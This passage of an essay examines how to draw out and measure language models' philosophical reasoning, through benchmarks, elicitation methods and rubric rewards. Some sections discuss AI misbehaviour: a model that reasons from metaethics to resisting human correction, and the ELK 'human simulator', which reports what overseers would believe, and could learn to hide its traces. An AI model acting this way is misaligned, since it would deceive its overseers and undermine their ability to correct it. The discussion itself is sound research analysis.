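The step from doubt to conflict is the weakest part of the argument. People can be unsure whether morality is objective and still keep their promises, and a judge can doubt the foundations of law and still apply it. An AI that was unsure about metaethics could still have good reasons to accept human control, such as the chance that its own philosophy is wrong and people could correct it. Dai aims for an AI that is completely certain that alignment is right, while Carlsmith asks only for AIs that follow instructions and don't go rogue.

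But this reply doesn't remove the pressure, because training can discourage an argument without demanding certainty. If a model sometimes reasons from metaethics to resisting correction, developers will penalise the result, and the penalty may also discourage the honest steps that led to it. Training may likewise discourage honest reasoning about whether to accept correction from people who are wrong about something important. Dai thinks accepting it would be hard to justify to a model that understood the matter better than they did.

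One commenter suggested dividing the work among three kinds of system. Some would do philosophical research without any sense of themselves as agents, others would act strategically for people and institutions, and others would just follow instructions. The research systems would have no personal stake in metaethics. This division could work, but a general-purpose chatbot combines all three roles, and developers train it as a whole.

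Even if Dai is right, the damage might be limited to certain topics. A model's views on personal identity or the nature of time rarely threaten anyone's control over it, so alignment training is unlikely to distort them. The argument applies best to questions about whom an AI should obey, what its values are and whether it has interests of its own.

Researchers could test Dai's hypothesis by comparing a model before and after alignment training. If Dai is right, the trained model should lean further towards anti-realism than the pretrained one. It should also judge an argument that an AI may follow its own conscience more harshly than the same argument about a human employee. The second comparison needs care because an AI and an employee differ in real ways. Until someone finds such an effect, Dai's conflict remains a plausible hypothesis about training, and its size is unmeasured.

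### Telling us what we would have thought

If training can make a model's answers worse than its ability, it might help to look past the answers to what the model represents internally. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the problem with an imaginary AI that guards a diamond. The AI predicts what a camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, then carries out a sequence whose predicted video looks good to people. The video may look good because the diamond is safe, or because a thief has taken it and tampered with the camera. To predict the video correctly after tampering, the AI must in some sense know about the tampering, so we would like to be able to ask it.

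One idea is to attach a "reporter" to the AI and train it on easy cases, where people are certain what happened. But two very different reporters would do equally well on these cases. Christiano and colleagues call one the direct translator, because it puts the AI's knowledge into human terms. The other, the human simulator, predicts what a person watching the video would believe and reports that. Their answers differ only when people are fooled. If people mislabel even a few training cases, the human simulator fits the labels better.

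*ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* imagines a conversation with a human simulator. The questioner asks the model whether it is now completely honest, and it says yes. When the questioner asks for an important superintelligent insight, the model blames all problems on the questioner's outgroup, and the questioner is delighted.

The same problem arises in philosophy. Suppose we train a model on ratings of arguments where the raters are confident and correct, such as the two critiques of the Aunt Dahlia argument. The model could learn to report how good an argument is, or how good the raters would think it is. Nothing in the training distinguishes these, but only the first is useful on a subtle argument that would fool the raters.

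Christiano and colleagues look for traces that would reveal a human simulator. In one example, a feature of the AI's plan makes tampering likely, but people don't understand why. A person who sees the diamond looking safe will think that either the vault's defences worked or someone faked the video, and that accepting one explanation leaves little need for the other. A human simulator would therefore treat the two as near alternatives across many cases, whereas a direct translator would report that they are unrelated, if they are. In philosophy, a similar trace might be that a model rates an objection more highly when it comes with a famous name. But Christiano and colleagues also sketch how a bad reporter could learn to remove such traces.

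The Alignment Research Center's *ARC's first technical report* describes the core difficulty in eliciting what an AI knows as mapping between the AI's model of the world and a human's. It uses the example of a diamond in a room with a camera, partly because the facts about the diamond are not "philosophically fraught". People know what it means for a camera to show what is really in the room. But they have no agreed model of what makes an argument good onto which they could map the AI's knowledge.

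### Facts that models know and don't state

There is good evidence that models know facts that they don't state. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, tested three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions, such as who wrote a book or which company makes a vehicle. For each question, they had the model generate 1,000 answers. They added the correct answer if it was missing, and then gave every answer a score. Their measure of knowledge is

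K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer)

They calculated K from external scores, which use the probabilities the model assigns to words, and from an internal score. The internal score comes from a probe, a simple classifier that estimates from the model's activations whether an answer is correct. If the internal score gives a higher K than every external one, the model has hidden knowledge.

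One question asked who produced the Volvo B58, a bus, though BMW also has an engine called B58. The two correct answers and four incorrect ones made eight pairs, each with one correct and one incorrect answer. Ranking the answers by how likely Gemma, one of the models, was to generate them put the correct answer first in three pairs. Ranking them by how likely Gemma was to call them true did so in five, and the probe did so in all eight.

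Averaged over all questions and models, K was 40% higher in relative terms with the internal score than with the best external one. The difference ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one although the model hadn't produced it once in 1,000 attempts. Repeated sampling would not help with those questions, even with a perfect judge. Using the probe to choose among the sampled answers raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy reached 32.0% when Gekhman and colleagues added the correct answers that the models had failed to generate to the sampled ones.

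Larger models may store more and still have trouble retrieving it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) tested 13 models on facts from Wikipedia and concluded that the most advanced models have stored nearly all of them, and that recall is now the bottleneck. Letting a model think before answering recovered 40 to 65% of the facts it had stored but couldn't state directly. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) tests recall by supplying the first token of the correct answer and letting the model complete it. As a control, it also supplies the beginnings of wrong answers of the same type that were equally probable in advance.

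These findings make it more plausible that models have unused philosophical ability, but producing a new argument takes more than retrieving a fact. A model can retrieve the name "Volvo Buses" from its parameters, but it has to construct a new objection to an argument about personal identity, and it might have every piece without being able to combine them. Cues are also less useful in philosophy, because telling a model that the second premise is the weakest does part of the philosophical work for it, while the first token of a company's name reveals little of the answer.

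The more promising parallel is the difference between producing an answer and recognising one. In every setting Gekhman and colleagues tried, asking the model whether each answer was true ranked the answers more accurately than using the model's probability of generating them. Perhaps a model can also recognise a better objection than it writes. But their probe learned which activations go with correct answers by training on questions with known answers, and a probe for good objections would need examples already known to be good.

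### Eliciting a concept without labels

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* tries to do without the labels. Its method, internal coherence maximisation, searches for a set of labels that make sense together according to the model. It gives each possible set a score:

U = αP − I

P measures how well the model can predict each label from all the others, I counts logical contradictions, and α sets the balance between them. For example, the model might label four claims as true or false: that lying is more harmless than honesty, that honesty is more harmless than lying, that cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and the reverse. Avoiding contradictions only requires labelling one claim in each pair false. But if the model has a concept of harmlessness, labelling honesty as more harmless than lying makes it easier to predict that writing correct code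 is more harmless than cheating. The search starts with about eight random labels, adds others one at a time and revises earlier ones when that raises the score.

The accuracy of models fine-tuned on these labels is close to what correct labels achieve:

| Task | Model's own labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Checking maths solutions | 77.0% | 78.1% |
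| Guessing a blogger's gender | 79.7% | 80.5% |

People guessed the bloggers' gender correctly only about 60% of the time, so the method brought out an ability that the model could hardly have learned from human labels.

A fourth task is closer to philosophy, because the model judges which of two responses is more helpful and harmless. Accuracy, measured as agreement with the majority of four human raters, was 65.5% after fine-tuning on individual people's ratings and 68.0% after fine-tuning on the model's own labels. This supports the worry that human ratings can limit a model's performance when the quality being judged is vague. But the model may only have become better at predicting what most people would say, which is what a human simulator does.

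The method can only bring out a concept that is already salient to the model, meaning one that stands out when the model processes the examples. The researchers showed this with poems. They imagined a person who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, and had a model judge which of two poems was better. The method did no better than guessing, because the model's concept of a good poem had nothing to do with the sun.

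Carlsmith wasn't sure why philosophy should be harder to elicit if it depends on human peculiarities. One possible reason is that the relevant standards may not be salient to the model. If "good philosophy" partly means good by the standards of a particular group of people, nothing leads a model to settle on that group's standards. The poem test exaggerates this difficulty, because the model had no information about the preference for the sun, whereas it was trained on a great deal of philosophy and criticism of philosophy. But that text contains many standards, and the method would find whichever one was most salient.

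The theoretical paper *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) makes the related point that methods of this kind work when the pretrained model's expectations are already a good approximation to what we want it to learn. If most of the reasoning about ethics in the pretraining text is bad, making the model's judgements more coherent could just give us a more consistent version of that bad reasoning.

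### What a "good argument" would need

Canavan and colleagues tested how such methods fail. In one experiment, they used political statements labeled separately for accuracy and political leaning. Even with a prompt about accuracy, nearly all of the methods produced labels that matched political leaning better than accuracy. A method for finding good arguments could easily find "arguments for conclusions that people like me accept" or "arguments in confident prose" instead.

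Another experiment mixed maths solutions with normative political claims, which say how things ought to be. A good method would give the maths confident scores and the political claims intermediate ones. None of the methods that worked without correct labels for the task did this. The maths accounted for less than 60% of the spread in their scores, when equal confidence about both would give about 50%. The mixture is artificial, as Canavan and colleagues admit, but this is one of the few results here that directly concerns questions without agreed answers. It is discouraging because a method that scores political claims about as confidently as maths won't show us when a philosophical question has no clear answer.

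As with the other elicitation methods, researchers need correct answers to confirm that these work, so they test them on maths and misconceptions. Canavan and colleagues warn that in real use, where such answers are missing, a method could fail unnoticed.

The quality of an argument can be read out of a model only if the model represents quality in a way that applies across topics, which it may not do. For example, it might represent the strength, centrality and correctness of a critique separately, as Cooper and colleagues' raters scored them, and have no overall measure.

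The logical constraints are also weaker in philosophy. Two different answers to a maths problem can't both be right, which rules out most wrong ways of labelling them, but arguments for and against free will can both be good. We can still require that two arguments not each be labelled better than the other. However, a complete ranking and its exact reverse both satisfy that rule, so the labels would have to depend almost entirely on the model's own expectations.

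To tell whether a measure tracks quality or just raters' opinions, we would also need arguments that we know the raters have misjudged. One possible source is arguments that philosophers once accepted and later rejected, such as those for logical positivism. But models have also been trained on the later criticism, so a model that rates these arguments poorly may just be repeating the current consensus.

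Changing the argument, as in Alice's case, would help a little here too. A measure that passed many such tests would usefully track whether objections apply. But it could still be badly wrong about which of two relevant objections matters more, and that is often what philosophers disagree about.

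## What tests of philosophical reasoning have found

Philosophical work has no answer key, so the closest available measure of its quality is agreement with people who know the subject. Cooper and colleagues measured how closely models match expert ratings of other people's arguments. In *The Counterexample Game*, Drucker and Mahowald (2026) had models produce small pieces of philosophy and asked five people, most of them philosophers, to judge the results. Both studies contain clues about an elicitation gap, though neither set out to measure one.

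### Rating critiques

The dataset of rated arguments consists of short texts that defend a position, together with critiques of them. The 2025 version has 951 rated critiques of 442 texts, on subjects from decision theory to politics. The texts come from books, magazines, forums and student coursework, among other places, and models wrote about half of the critiques. Raters score each critique from 0 to 1 on seven qualities:

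- Centrality is how much of the position would fall if the claims under attack were false.
- Strength is how far the critique succeeds against those claims.
- Correctness is the share of its statements that are true.
- Clarity is how well a patient reader can pin down what it means.
- Dead weight is the share of the text that does nothing for the argument.
- Single issue is whether the critique sticks to one point.
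- The overall score starts from centrality times strength, and the rater then adjusts it for insight, errors and the like.

The rubric defines centrality and strength fairly precisely. Suppose a text argues that Z is 75% likely because either of two independent claims, X and Y, would establish it, and each is 50% likely. Refuting X lowers Z from 75% to 50%, a third of the way to zero, so an attack on X has a centrality of about 1/3. If the critique only halves confidence in X, its strength is 0.5, and it refutes about a sixth of the position. An appeal to authority, such as "most philosophers think dualism is false", gets no credit for strength.

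To score a model, the researchers ask it to rate the same critiques and compare its ratings with those of Emery Cooper, who rated 946 of the 951. One measure looks only at whether the model puts critiques in the right order. Take two critiques of the same text, i and j, where Cooper's overall scores are r_i and r_j, with r_i the higher, and the model's are m_i and m_j. Then

loss = 0 if m_i > m_j

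loss = (r_i − r_j) / 2 if m_i = m_j

loss = r_i − r_j if m_i < m_j

If Cooper scores two critiques 0.45 and 0.43, a model that reverses their order has a loss of only 0.02. The researchers average the loss over all pairs for one text, then over all the texts.

GPT-5 did best, with a loss of 0.080, compared with 0.173 for random ratings. Random ratings lose half of the gap between two critiques on average, so the average gap must be about 0.35. GPT-5 lost about 23% of that, as if it had put 23% of the pairs in the wrong order, with each pair weighted by the size of its gap.

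Scores mostly rose with general ability. Newer and larger models usually beat older and smaller ones, and the weakest two, GPT-4.1 nano and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, did no better than chance. Cooper and colleagues had thought that training models to please users or to avoid challenging accepted ideas might make more capable models worse judges. If such training does harm, it wasn't enough to reverse the overall pattern.

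### How far the models are from the experts

The other measure is a weighted distance between the model's ratings and Cooper's:

loss = 0.5 × overall + 0.2 × (centrality × strength) + 0.1 × correctness + 0.1 × clarity + 0.05 × dead weight + 0.05 × single issue

Each term is the absolute difference between the two ratings. If Cooper finds a critique too unclear to assess, only the clarity and overall scores count.

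For example, Claude Opus 4 agreed exactly with Cooper that the bad critique about Aunt Dahlia was central, clear, concise and about one issue. But it gave the critique 0.9 for strength, 1 for correctness and 0.9 overall, while Cooper gave it 0 for all three. The loss is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.73, about three times the model's average. Despite this error, Opus 4 would have had no loss on the ranking measure if it had given 0.95 to the good critique of the same argument, because the pair would have been in the right order.

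Other experts also rated some of the critiques, which shows how close to Cooper a competent person gets. The table gives their distance from her initial ratings, with GPT-5's distance on the same critiques:

| Expert | Critiques | Expert's loss | GPT-5's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oesterheld | 209 | 0.139 | 0.208 |
| Nguyen | 103 | 0.151 | 0.211 |
| Kastner | 127 | 0.159 | 0.204 |

GPT-5 differed from Cooper more than any of her colleagues did, but not by a huge amount. The colleagues had worked on the same project with the same rubric, so an outside philosopher might have differed more.

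The team also had four to six people rate 52 critiques separately, then discuss them for seven or eight hours. The discussion settled most of the large disagreements. Three remained, including one over a critique of the argument that lack of money doesn't make anyone unfree because only interference by other people can. The critique is that it would be odd to call someone unfree to walk if their government removed their legs at birth, but not if they were born without legs. Cooper rated the critique 0.35 overall, and three colleagues gave it 0.70, 0.70 and 0.78. They differed over how compelling they found the comparison. A model whose rating matched the three colleagues' would lose points, because most of the scores use Cooper's ratings alone.

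Cooper also revised her own ratings. Before she saw anyone else's, she went back over nearly all of her ratings for these 52 critiques, and her average distance from the group's eventual verdict fell from 0.123 to 0.077, compared with 0.169 for GPT-5. The second look cut an expert's distance by more than a third, so people also have something like an elicitation gap on this task. She could check her ratings against those of the best model judges, but felt that rereading had helped far more. The study reports no similar second look by GPT-5.

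### Weak elicitation or missing ability

GPT-5's 0.080, like every other result in the ranking, came from a plain prompt that briefly explained the overall score and gave no worked examples. Worked examples led to more thorough reasoning, but Cooper and colleagues don't report how much the scores improved. The team first offered the data to other researchers in *Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available*, along with what it called "half-baked" prompts for making models better critics. The ranking doesn't use these prompts either.

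Part of the shortfall looks like poor calibration. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash was better than the older Gemini 2.0 Flash at ranking critiques (0.118 against 0.143, where lower is better), but its ratings were further from Cooper's on the weighted distance (0.375 against 0.318). The newer model could probably tell better critiques from worse ones but used the scale differently. Showing it a few examples of critiques that score 0.3 might fix most of that difference. Cooper and colleagues warn that leniency can dominate measures of distance. Only a few of the best models had a lower squared error than a program that gives every critique the dataset's average score (a bit over 0.3).

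The Aunt Dahlia mistake is harder to classify. Opus 4 noticed that the premise only describes a belief, which was the observation it needed, but its further reasoning led it to reject that observation. This suggests it had the ability and didn't use it. But some mistakes of this kind persisted despite worked examples, which suggests the ability was missing in those cases, though no one has yet tried fine-tuning, which could change that conclusion.

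A good score could also overstate a judge's ability. Model-written critiques in the dataset are disproportionately weak, and long critiques by the researchers themselves are almost always strong. Cooper and colleagues suspect that a judge could do well just by picking up on such differences. The raters couldn't see who had written each critique, but it was often obvious. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* used 763 critiques, all written by people, which removes the most obvious cue but not the cue from length.

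The dataset is also biased in the opposite direction, because the team deliberately added model-written critiques on which its best model judges disagreed. It therefore contains more cases that are hard for those judges than a random collection of arguments would.

### Whether "thinking" helps

Many models have a "thinking" mode like o1's, which comes from training on reasoning that reaches correct answers. Thinking has greatly raised scores in maths and programming. Cooper and colleagues compared ten pairs of models, with and without thinking, on ranking critiques. Six did better with it, three did worse and one was unchanged. Claude Opus 4.1's loss fell from 0.090 to 0.086, for example, while Claude Sonnet 4's rose from 0.098 to 0.112. Most of the differences were small compared with the uncertainty in the scores.

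The prompt told every model to think step by step, so the models without the thinking mode also reasoned in writing. The comparison therefore shows that the special training added little to ordinary written reasoning. Cooper and colleagues guess that training on problems with checkable answers doesn't carry over well to conceptual ones.

Later work on logic fits this guess. *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (2026) tested inferences for which formal validity and everyday acceptability can differ. For example, "The shop is open, so the shop is open or pigs can fly" is valid, but nobody would say it. Reasoning models did well where the two standards agreed but much worse where they differed. In the latter cases, models without the special training, when prompted to reason step by step, often beat reasoning models built from the same base. Perhaps the training teaches models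 to apply formal rules even where the question calls for something else. That would be a problem of disposition, and more thinking time might make it worse.

### The Counterexample Game

Philosophers have tested definitions against counterexamples at least since Plato. In the *Republic*, Cephalus suggests that justice is paying what you owe, and Socrates asks about a friend who lends you a weapon and wants it back after going mad. Drucker and Mahowald turned this into a game for models:

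1. Start with a simple definition, such as "A person you like who also likes you" for a friend.
2. Ask a model for a realistic case that the definition gets wrong.
3. Ask another copy of the model, or a different model, to repair the definition.
4. Repeat with the repaired definition.

The experiments used 20 concepts, including game, neighbour, lying and forgiving. In one version, Claude Opus 4.5 played against itself for ten rounds, six times for each concept, which gave 1,200 counterexamples. In the other, GPT-5 and two older models from different companies, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, took random turns for 50 rounds.

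Drucker, Mahowald and three graduate students in philosophy then judged 60 counterexamples from the early rounds of Opus's games against itself. On average they accepted 32% as valid, while Opus 4.5, acting as judge, accepted 60%.

Some of the counterexamples were good. Opus objected to the definition "A game is an activity done for fun" by pointing out that a stressed professional may play poker without enjoying it, and poker is still a game. All five people accepted this counterexample. All five rejected a case about a rural family whose nearest neighbour lives two miles away, meant to refute a definition requiring "close proximity", and so did Opus when acting as judge. Two miles can be close in the country.

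The game also produced real disputes. One definition was that accusing someone means saying they did something wrong, and the proposed counterexample was a mother telling her child, "You left the milk out again." Three people accepted the counterexample. A fourth thought that the mother was accusing the child and that the definition covered the case, and the fifth found the definition ambiguous.

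### How well people and the model agreed

Raw agreement is misleading here, because two people who reject most counterexamples will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is how often two judges agree and p_e is how often they would agree by chance. If each person accepts 32% at random, they agree 0.32² + 0.68² ≈ 56% of the time. The ten pairs of people agreed on 68% of the counterexamples on average, which gives a kappa of only about 0.26. For individual pairs, kappa ran from 0.10 to 0.38, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

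Opus 4.5 agreed with individual people about as well as they agreed with one another. Its kappa with individuals ranged from 0.23 to 0.46, and its kappa with the majority verdict was 0.42. The latter is higher than the kappa between any two people, but the comparison favors the model because a majority verdict is less erratic than one person's.

The model's main fault as a judge was leniency. Drucker and Mahowald report enough to work out how the 300 individual human judgements compare with the model's:

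| | Opus 4.5 accepted | Opus 4.5 rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Person accepted | 84 | 12 |
| Person rejected | 96 | 108 |

Opus accepted 88% of the counterexamples that a person accepted, but also 47% of those that a person rejected. The second figure is worse than the 30% assumed for the invented judge in the earlier illustration. Philosophers can also be too strict. Four of the five people denied that make-believe without rules is a game, while Opus argued that it is one by appealing to developmental psychologists, game theorists and ordinary usage. The appeal to ordinary usage has some merit, since children do call it a game.

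The table's better evidence about elicitation is that Opus, acting as judge, rejected 40% of the counterexamples it had written. It could recognize flaws in these counterexamples but produced them anyway. Discarding them raises the share that people accept from 32% to 47%, a fairly large gain without further training. More than half of the remaining counterexamples would still not convince a typical person in the study, and no amount of such checking would remove the flawed ones that Opus had accepted as judge.

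### Longer definitions, but not better ones

The counterexamples got worse as the games went on. In Opus's games against itself, the model judge accepted 69% of the objections to the original definitions but only 17% to 30% of those in the later rounds. In the mixed games, the share accepted fell from 48% to 9% over 50 rounds. The judge was lenient, so people would probably have accepted fewer.

Better definitions are harder to attack, but improvement may not fully explain the fall in valid counterexamples. In the mixed games, the model judge's ratings of the definitions' accuracy rose slightly over the first two rounds and then stopped rising. Meanwhile, the average definition grew from 11 words to 95, and many turned into lists of special cases. Drucker and Mahowald suspect that models may treat length as a sign of quality.

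The set-up explains some of this. The instructions asked for a counterexample in every round, so a model that couldn't fault a definition still had to produce one, and the next model had to repair a definition that might have been fine. A philosopher asked to make that repair would say that the objection fails. Giving the models the full history of the game barely changed how many valid counterexamples Opus produced. The history might have mattered more if the models had been free to reject an objection or go back to an earlier definition.

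Drucker and Mahowald suggest correcting for the preference for long texts, but they don't report trying several counterexamples per round and keeping the best, or fine-tuning on cases that philosophers accepted. They also didn't have people play the game under the same conditions. Human philosophers improve definitions over decades, but they might also produce lists of exceptions if given ten rounds in an afternoon. So the study shows that this loop, run this way, doesn't lead to better definitions, but it is weaker evidence that Opus 4.5 couldn't have produced them.

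### Results with newer models

In August 2026, *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) tested several of the newer models that have replaced GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers enlarged their dataset to 1,461 arguments against 560 texts, with 2,140 ratings, and combined it with two other tests to form the index. One measures whether a model's opinions are logically consistent. For example, a model shouldn't think it more likely that A and B are both true than that A is true. The other measures knowledge of decision theory. Rating arguments makes up 60% of the index, and the other two tests make up 20% each.

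Claude Opus 5 scored highest, at 73.6, on a scale where random guessing gets 0. The team estimates that a perfect reasoner would get about 91, because the human ratings contain noise. Scores have risen roughly linearly since late 2024. Two members of the team work for Anthropic, which developed Opus 5, but the ratings come mainly from Cooper at Redwood Research.

The scoring has changed too. According to Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI progress, the score is now the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100. A model that rates every critique 0.2 too high loses no points under this measure, which removes much of the problem with leniency. The estimated ceiling is about 85, and the team loosely expects models to start approaching it in about a year.

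The models ran at their maximum effort and token limits, so low settings can't explain a weak result. But scores may have risen either because newer models have more ability or just because they use it more readily. A 2025 model given good worked examples might have matched a later model without them.

*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* explains that fine-tuning on this task is awkward because the dataset contains many expert ratings but few written explanations of them, which leaves little data for training a model to imitate expert reasoning. Explanations also take people much longer to produce than ratings. The project therefore tries to get a rating from the model without any written reasoning. Evaluators currently sample several chains of reasoning for each critique and average the ratings, which takes a lot of compute and still leaves considerable random variation.

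The index also measures only how well models judge arguments. Cooper and colleagues hope to add a measure of how well models write them. In their method, one model writes a new critique of a text in the dataset, and another rates it after seeing experts' ratings of existing critiques of that text. The team says this gives fairly accurate ratings.

A study of fiction suggests rechecking such judges whenever the models they grade improve. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) used a model judge that had agreed well with human ratings of stories. On closely matched pairs of stories by the latest models, the judge nearly always preferred the one from a model that had reasoned first, but human readers showed no overall preference. If the same happened with philosophical critiques, a developer could see scores rise steadily for years without philosophers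 noticing any improvement.

### Skill and opinion in decision theory

Philosophical skill is easier to test when it can be separated from opinion, and decision theory allows this to an unusual degree. Philosophers disagree about whether to take one box or two in Newcomb's problem, but they agree about what each theory recommends. Evidential decision theory recommends the act that would be the best news, which is taking one box. Causal decision theory, which counts only what your act causes, recommends taking two. A model can be right or wrong about these recommendations regardless of which theory it endorses.

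In December 2024, Oesterheld and colleagues published a dataset of questions about Newcomb-like problems that measured skill separately from attitude. *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder* recounts their finding that models with more skill were more likely to take one box, as were models that scored higher on general tests.

The correlation could support one-boxing if more skilled models favor it because they reason better, as Wei Dai, who thinks that two-boxing is a mistake, might expect. But these models may also have picked up more of the text in which people argue for one-boxing, or their training may differ in some other way. The correlation isn't enough to distinguish these explanations. It was also between models, so it doesn't show that making a particular model better at decision theory would change its answer.

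Two informal tests followed. In June 2025, a forum user found that every model he tried took one box in Newcomb's problem. The post about "smoking thirders" repeated this with models from early 2026 and added Sleeping Beauty and the Smoking Lesion problem, in which a gene causes both a desire to smoke and cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. The models took one box, chose to smoke and gave a probability of a third in Sleeping Beauty. Causal decision theory recommends smoking but also taking both boxes, while simple evidential decision theory recommends taking one box but not smoking, so the models weren't simply following either. They may have a more sophisticated theory, or they may just give the most popular answer to each puzzle.

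The current benchmark separates skill from opinion. According to Epoch AI, 407 of its multiple-choice questions have objectively correct answers, which a second expert checked, and another 130 ask about attitudes and don't count towards the score. Guessing would get 40% of the skill questions right. Claude Fable 5 got 98%, so there is hardly any hidden ability left to elicit on questions of this kind. But knowing exactly what every theory recommends doesn't settle which one to believe, and the benchmark doesn't measure how well a model makes that judgment.

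### Research papers that nobody could score automatically

The tests so far involve short pieces of reasoning. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents a much longer task outside philosophy. The agents had to decide what evidence would settle a question and notice when an approach had failed. No program can score either of these.

Researchers took the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to write a paper on each. One question was about the "personas" that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when new data differ from a model's training data. The agents had six days, $3,000 for calls to the model, further credit for computing, and internet access, but they could not see the original papers. Researchers who had written those papers then reviewed the results as they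 would a conference submission.

The agents did all the engineering. They debugged their own computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, which most of the collaborators surveyed beforehand had not expected. But the reviewers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. One reviewer objected that the agent had tried a few signals, found nothing, and concluded that no such signal existed. He called this "a huge leap, a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy".

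The reviewers may have been harsh, because they knew an AI had written the papers and they had already answered the questions in their own way. There were also only two papers. But Kirgis and colleagues think the papers were unambiguously poor, and the scores were so far below acceptance that a somewhat kinder reviewer would probably have rejected them too.

This test shows signs of weak elicitation. Both agents left more than half of their budget for model calls unspent. Kirgis and colleagues had seen agents rush in trial runs and told these two to explore for longer, but the agent working on personas settled on an approach after five of its planned 42 hours of exploration. The researchers also extended the deadline by a day, but neither paper improved enough to matter.

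Repeating one experiment with another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in its own developer's harness reproduced nearly all of the failures, which makes it less likely that the harness caused them. Better elicitation might still reduce them, since nobody fine-tuned a model on good research decisions, and many of the collaborators thought a better harness or model might help. Kirgis and colleagues plan to try newer models.

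The agents' reviews of their own work are the most revealing part. A copy of the model that saw only the finished paper found the same fallacy as the human reviewer, which was to conclude that nothing would work because six hand-designed statistics had failed. Like Opus 4.5 in the Counterexample Game, the model could recognise a bad inference it had just made. It was worse at judging which faults mattered most. Its reviews listed the fatal ones among many small ones, and the agent responded by adding caveats instead of rethinking the experiments. When an outside reviewing tool recommended accepting an early draft, both agents gave its verdict too much weight.

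Kirgis and colleagues suggest that models may be better at judging research than at doing it, in which case models' reviews could help train them to do better research. They add that they can't tell how accurate the reviews were, because both papers deserved rejection and a reviewer that rejected everything would have seemed just as accurate.

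## Proposals for drawing out philosophical ability and confirming it

Models often seem to judge arguments better than they write them. Claude Opus 4.5, for instance, rejected many of its own counterexamples. Developers could use that judgement to train better writing, and several proposals for drawing out philosophical ability do this in some form. Others try to depend less on any judge. Some would improve a model's answers, while others would only tell us how good the answers are:

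| Proposal | Does it improve answers? | Does it test them? |
|---|---|---|
| Train on the best human examples | Yes | No |
| Have experts grade answers, directly or through a rubric | Yes, if developers train on the grades | Yes |
| Have each generation of models grade the next | Yes | Yes |
| Choose ways of reasoning that work on checkable questions | Yes, if the skill transfers | Only on the checkable questions |
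| Look for consistency and for agreement between models | Not much | Yes |
| Have models debate each other | Yes, if developers train on the results | Yes |
| Train where philosophy is useful for another goal | It may add ability without drawing it out | No |
| Understand philosophical method first | Indirectly | Indirectly |

### Learning from the best human work

Carlsmith would start by collecting excellent examples of human philosophy and training models on them. Models have already learned from a lot of good philosophy, but pretraining mixes it with everything else. He is most interested in reasoning "in practice", where someone has to decide how a concept applies to a live case. Suppose a doctor has to describe a risky operation to a frightened patient without steering the patient's choice. Her account of why she chose certain words would show how a careful person avoids manipulation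 without a definition of it. An academic paper defending a definition of manipulation would mostly leave this out.

Carlsmith would also train skills that philosophy shares with other fields, such as legal reasoning and the calibration of good forecasters. These are easier to practise, and some can be tested on questions with correct answers.

The proposal assumes that a model will learn the skill behind the examples and not just their style or conclusions. Worked examples made models reason more thoroughly about critiques, which is mildly encouraging. But training a model to imitate people does little to make it better than they are. A participant in the forum discussion about plausibility called imitation a reasonable baseline, but expected it to fall clearly short of useful answers without further optimisation.

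Carlsmith's next step is to have top experts grade what the models write. An expert may recognise a good argument that she couldn't have produced, so training on her grades could improve a model more than training on her essays. But grading takes a lot of her time. Cooper and colleagues report that rating a critique takes 5 to 15 minutes on average when the texts are short. One medical training set discussed below has 12,519 questions. At ten minutes each, grading one answer to each question would take about 2,100 hours, roughly a year of full-time work, and reinforcement learning requires grades for many answers to each question. In practice, a model has to do most of the grading, following instructions from experts.

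Grades are also weak evidence of how a model will reason on questions unlike those in its training. Carlsmith wants researchers to study this directly, for example by letting models reflect on their own ethical views, and perhaps even modify themselves in a safely contained setting, and seeing what views they end up with. Such experiments could show whether a model's views are stable, though someone would still have to judge whether they are sensible.

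### Rewards from a rubric

A rubric is a list of criteria that a grader checks one at a time. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) points out that rubrics split an evaluation into parts that people can inspect, but also that ambiguous wording affects how well the training works. A common way to turn a rubric into a reward is to give each criterion a weight and calculate

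reward = (weight of good criteria met + weight of bad criteria avoided) / (total weight)

In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), a model writes a separate rubric for each question, working from a reference answer that represents an ideal response. It labels each criterion essential, important, optional or a pitfall. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes an experiment that used automatic checks for closed problems and rubrics for open-ended ones. The combination worked better than either reward alone.

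Much of this research concerns medicine and science. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), for instance, tests a method for stopping models from exploiting rubrics on medical questions. No published experiment seems to have used rubric rewards to train a model in philosophy. Cooper and colleagues have a detailed rubric for philosophical critiques, but they use it to measure how well models judge critiques, not to reward models for writing them.

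The medical approach would be hard to copy directly because philosophy has no reference answers. A rubric based on one philosopher's ideal answer about free will would reward agreement with that philosopher. Cooper and colleagues avoid this by scoring every critique on the same general qualities, such as centrality and strength. But a critique's overall quality isn't the sum of its scores on these qualities. The bad critique of the Aunt Dahlia argument is central, clear, free of dead weight and about one issue, but it is also wrong and has no force. If the six criteria have equal weight, it scores 4/6, or 67%, on the formula above, although the human raters gave it almost nothing overall.

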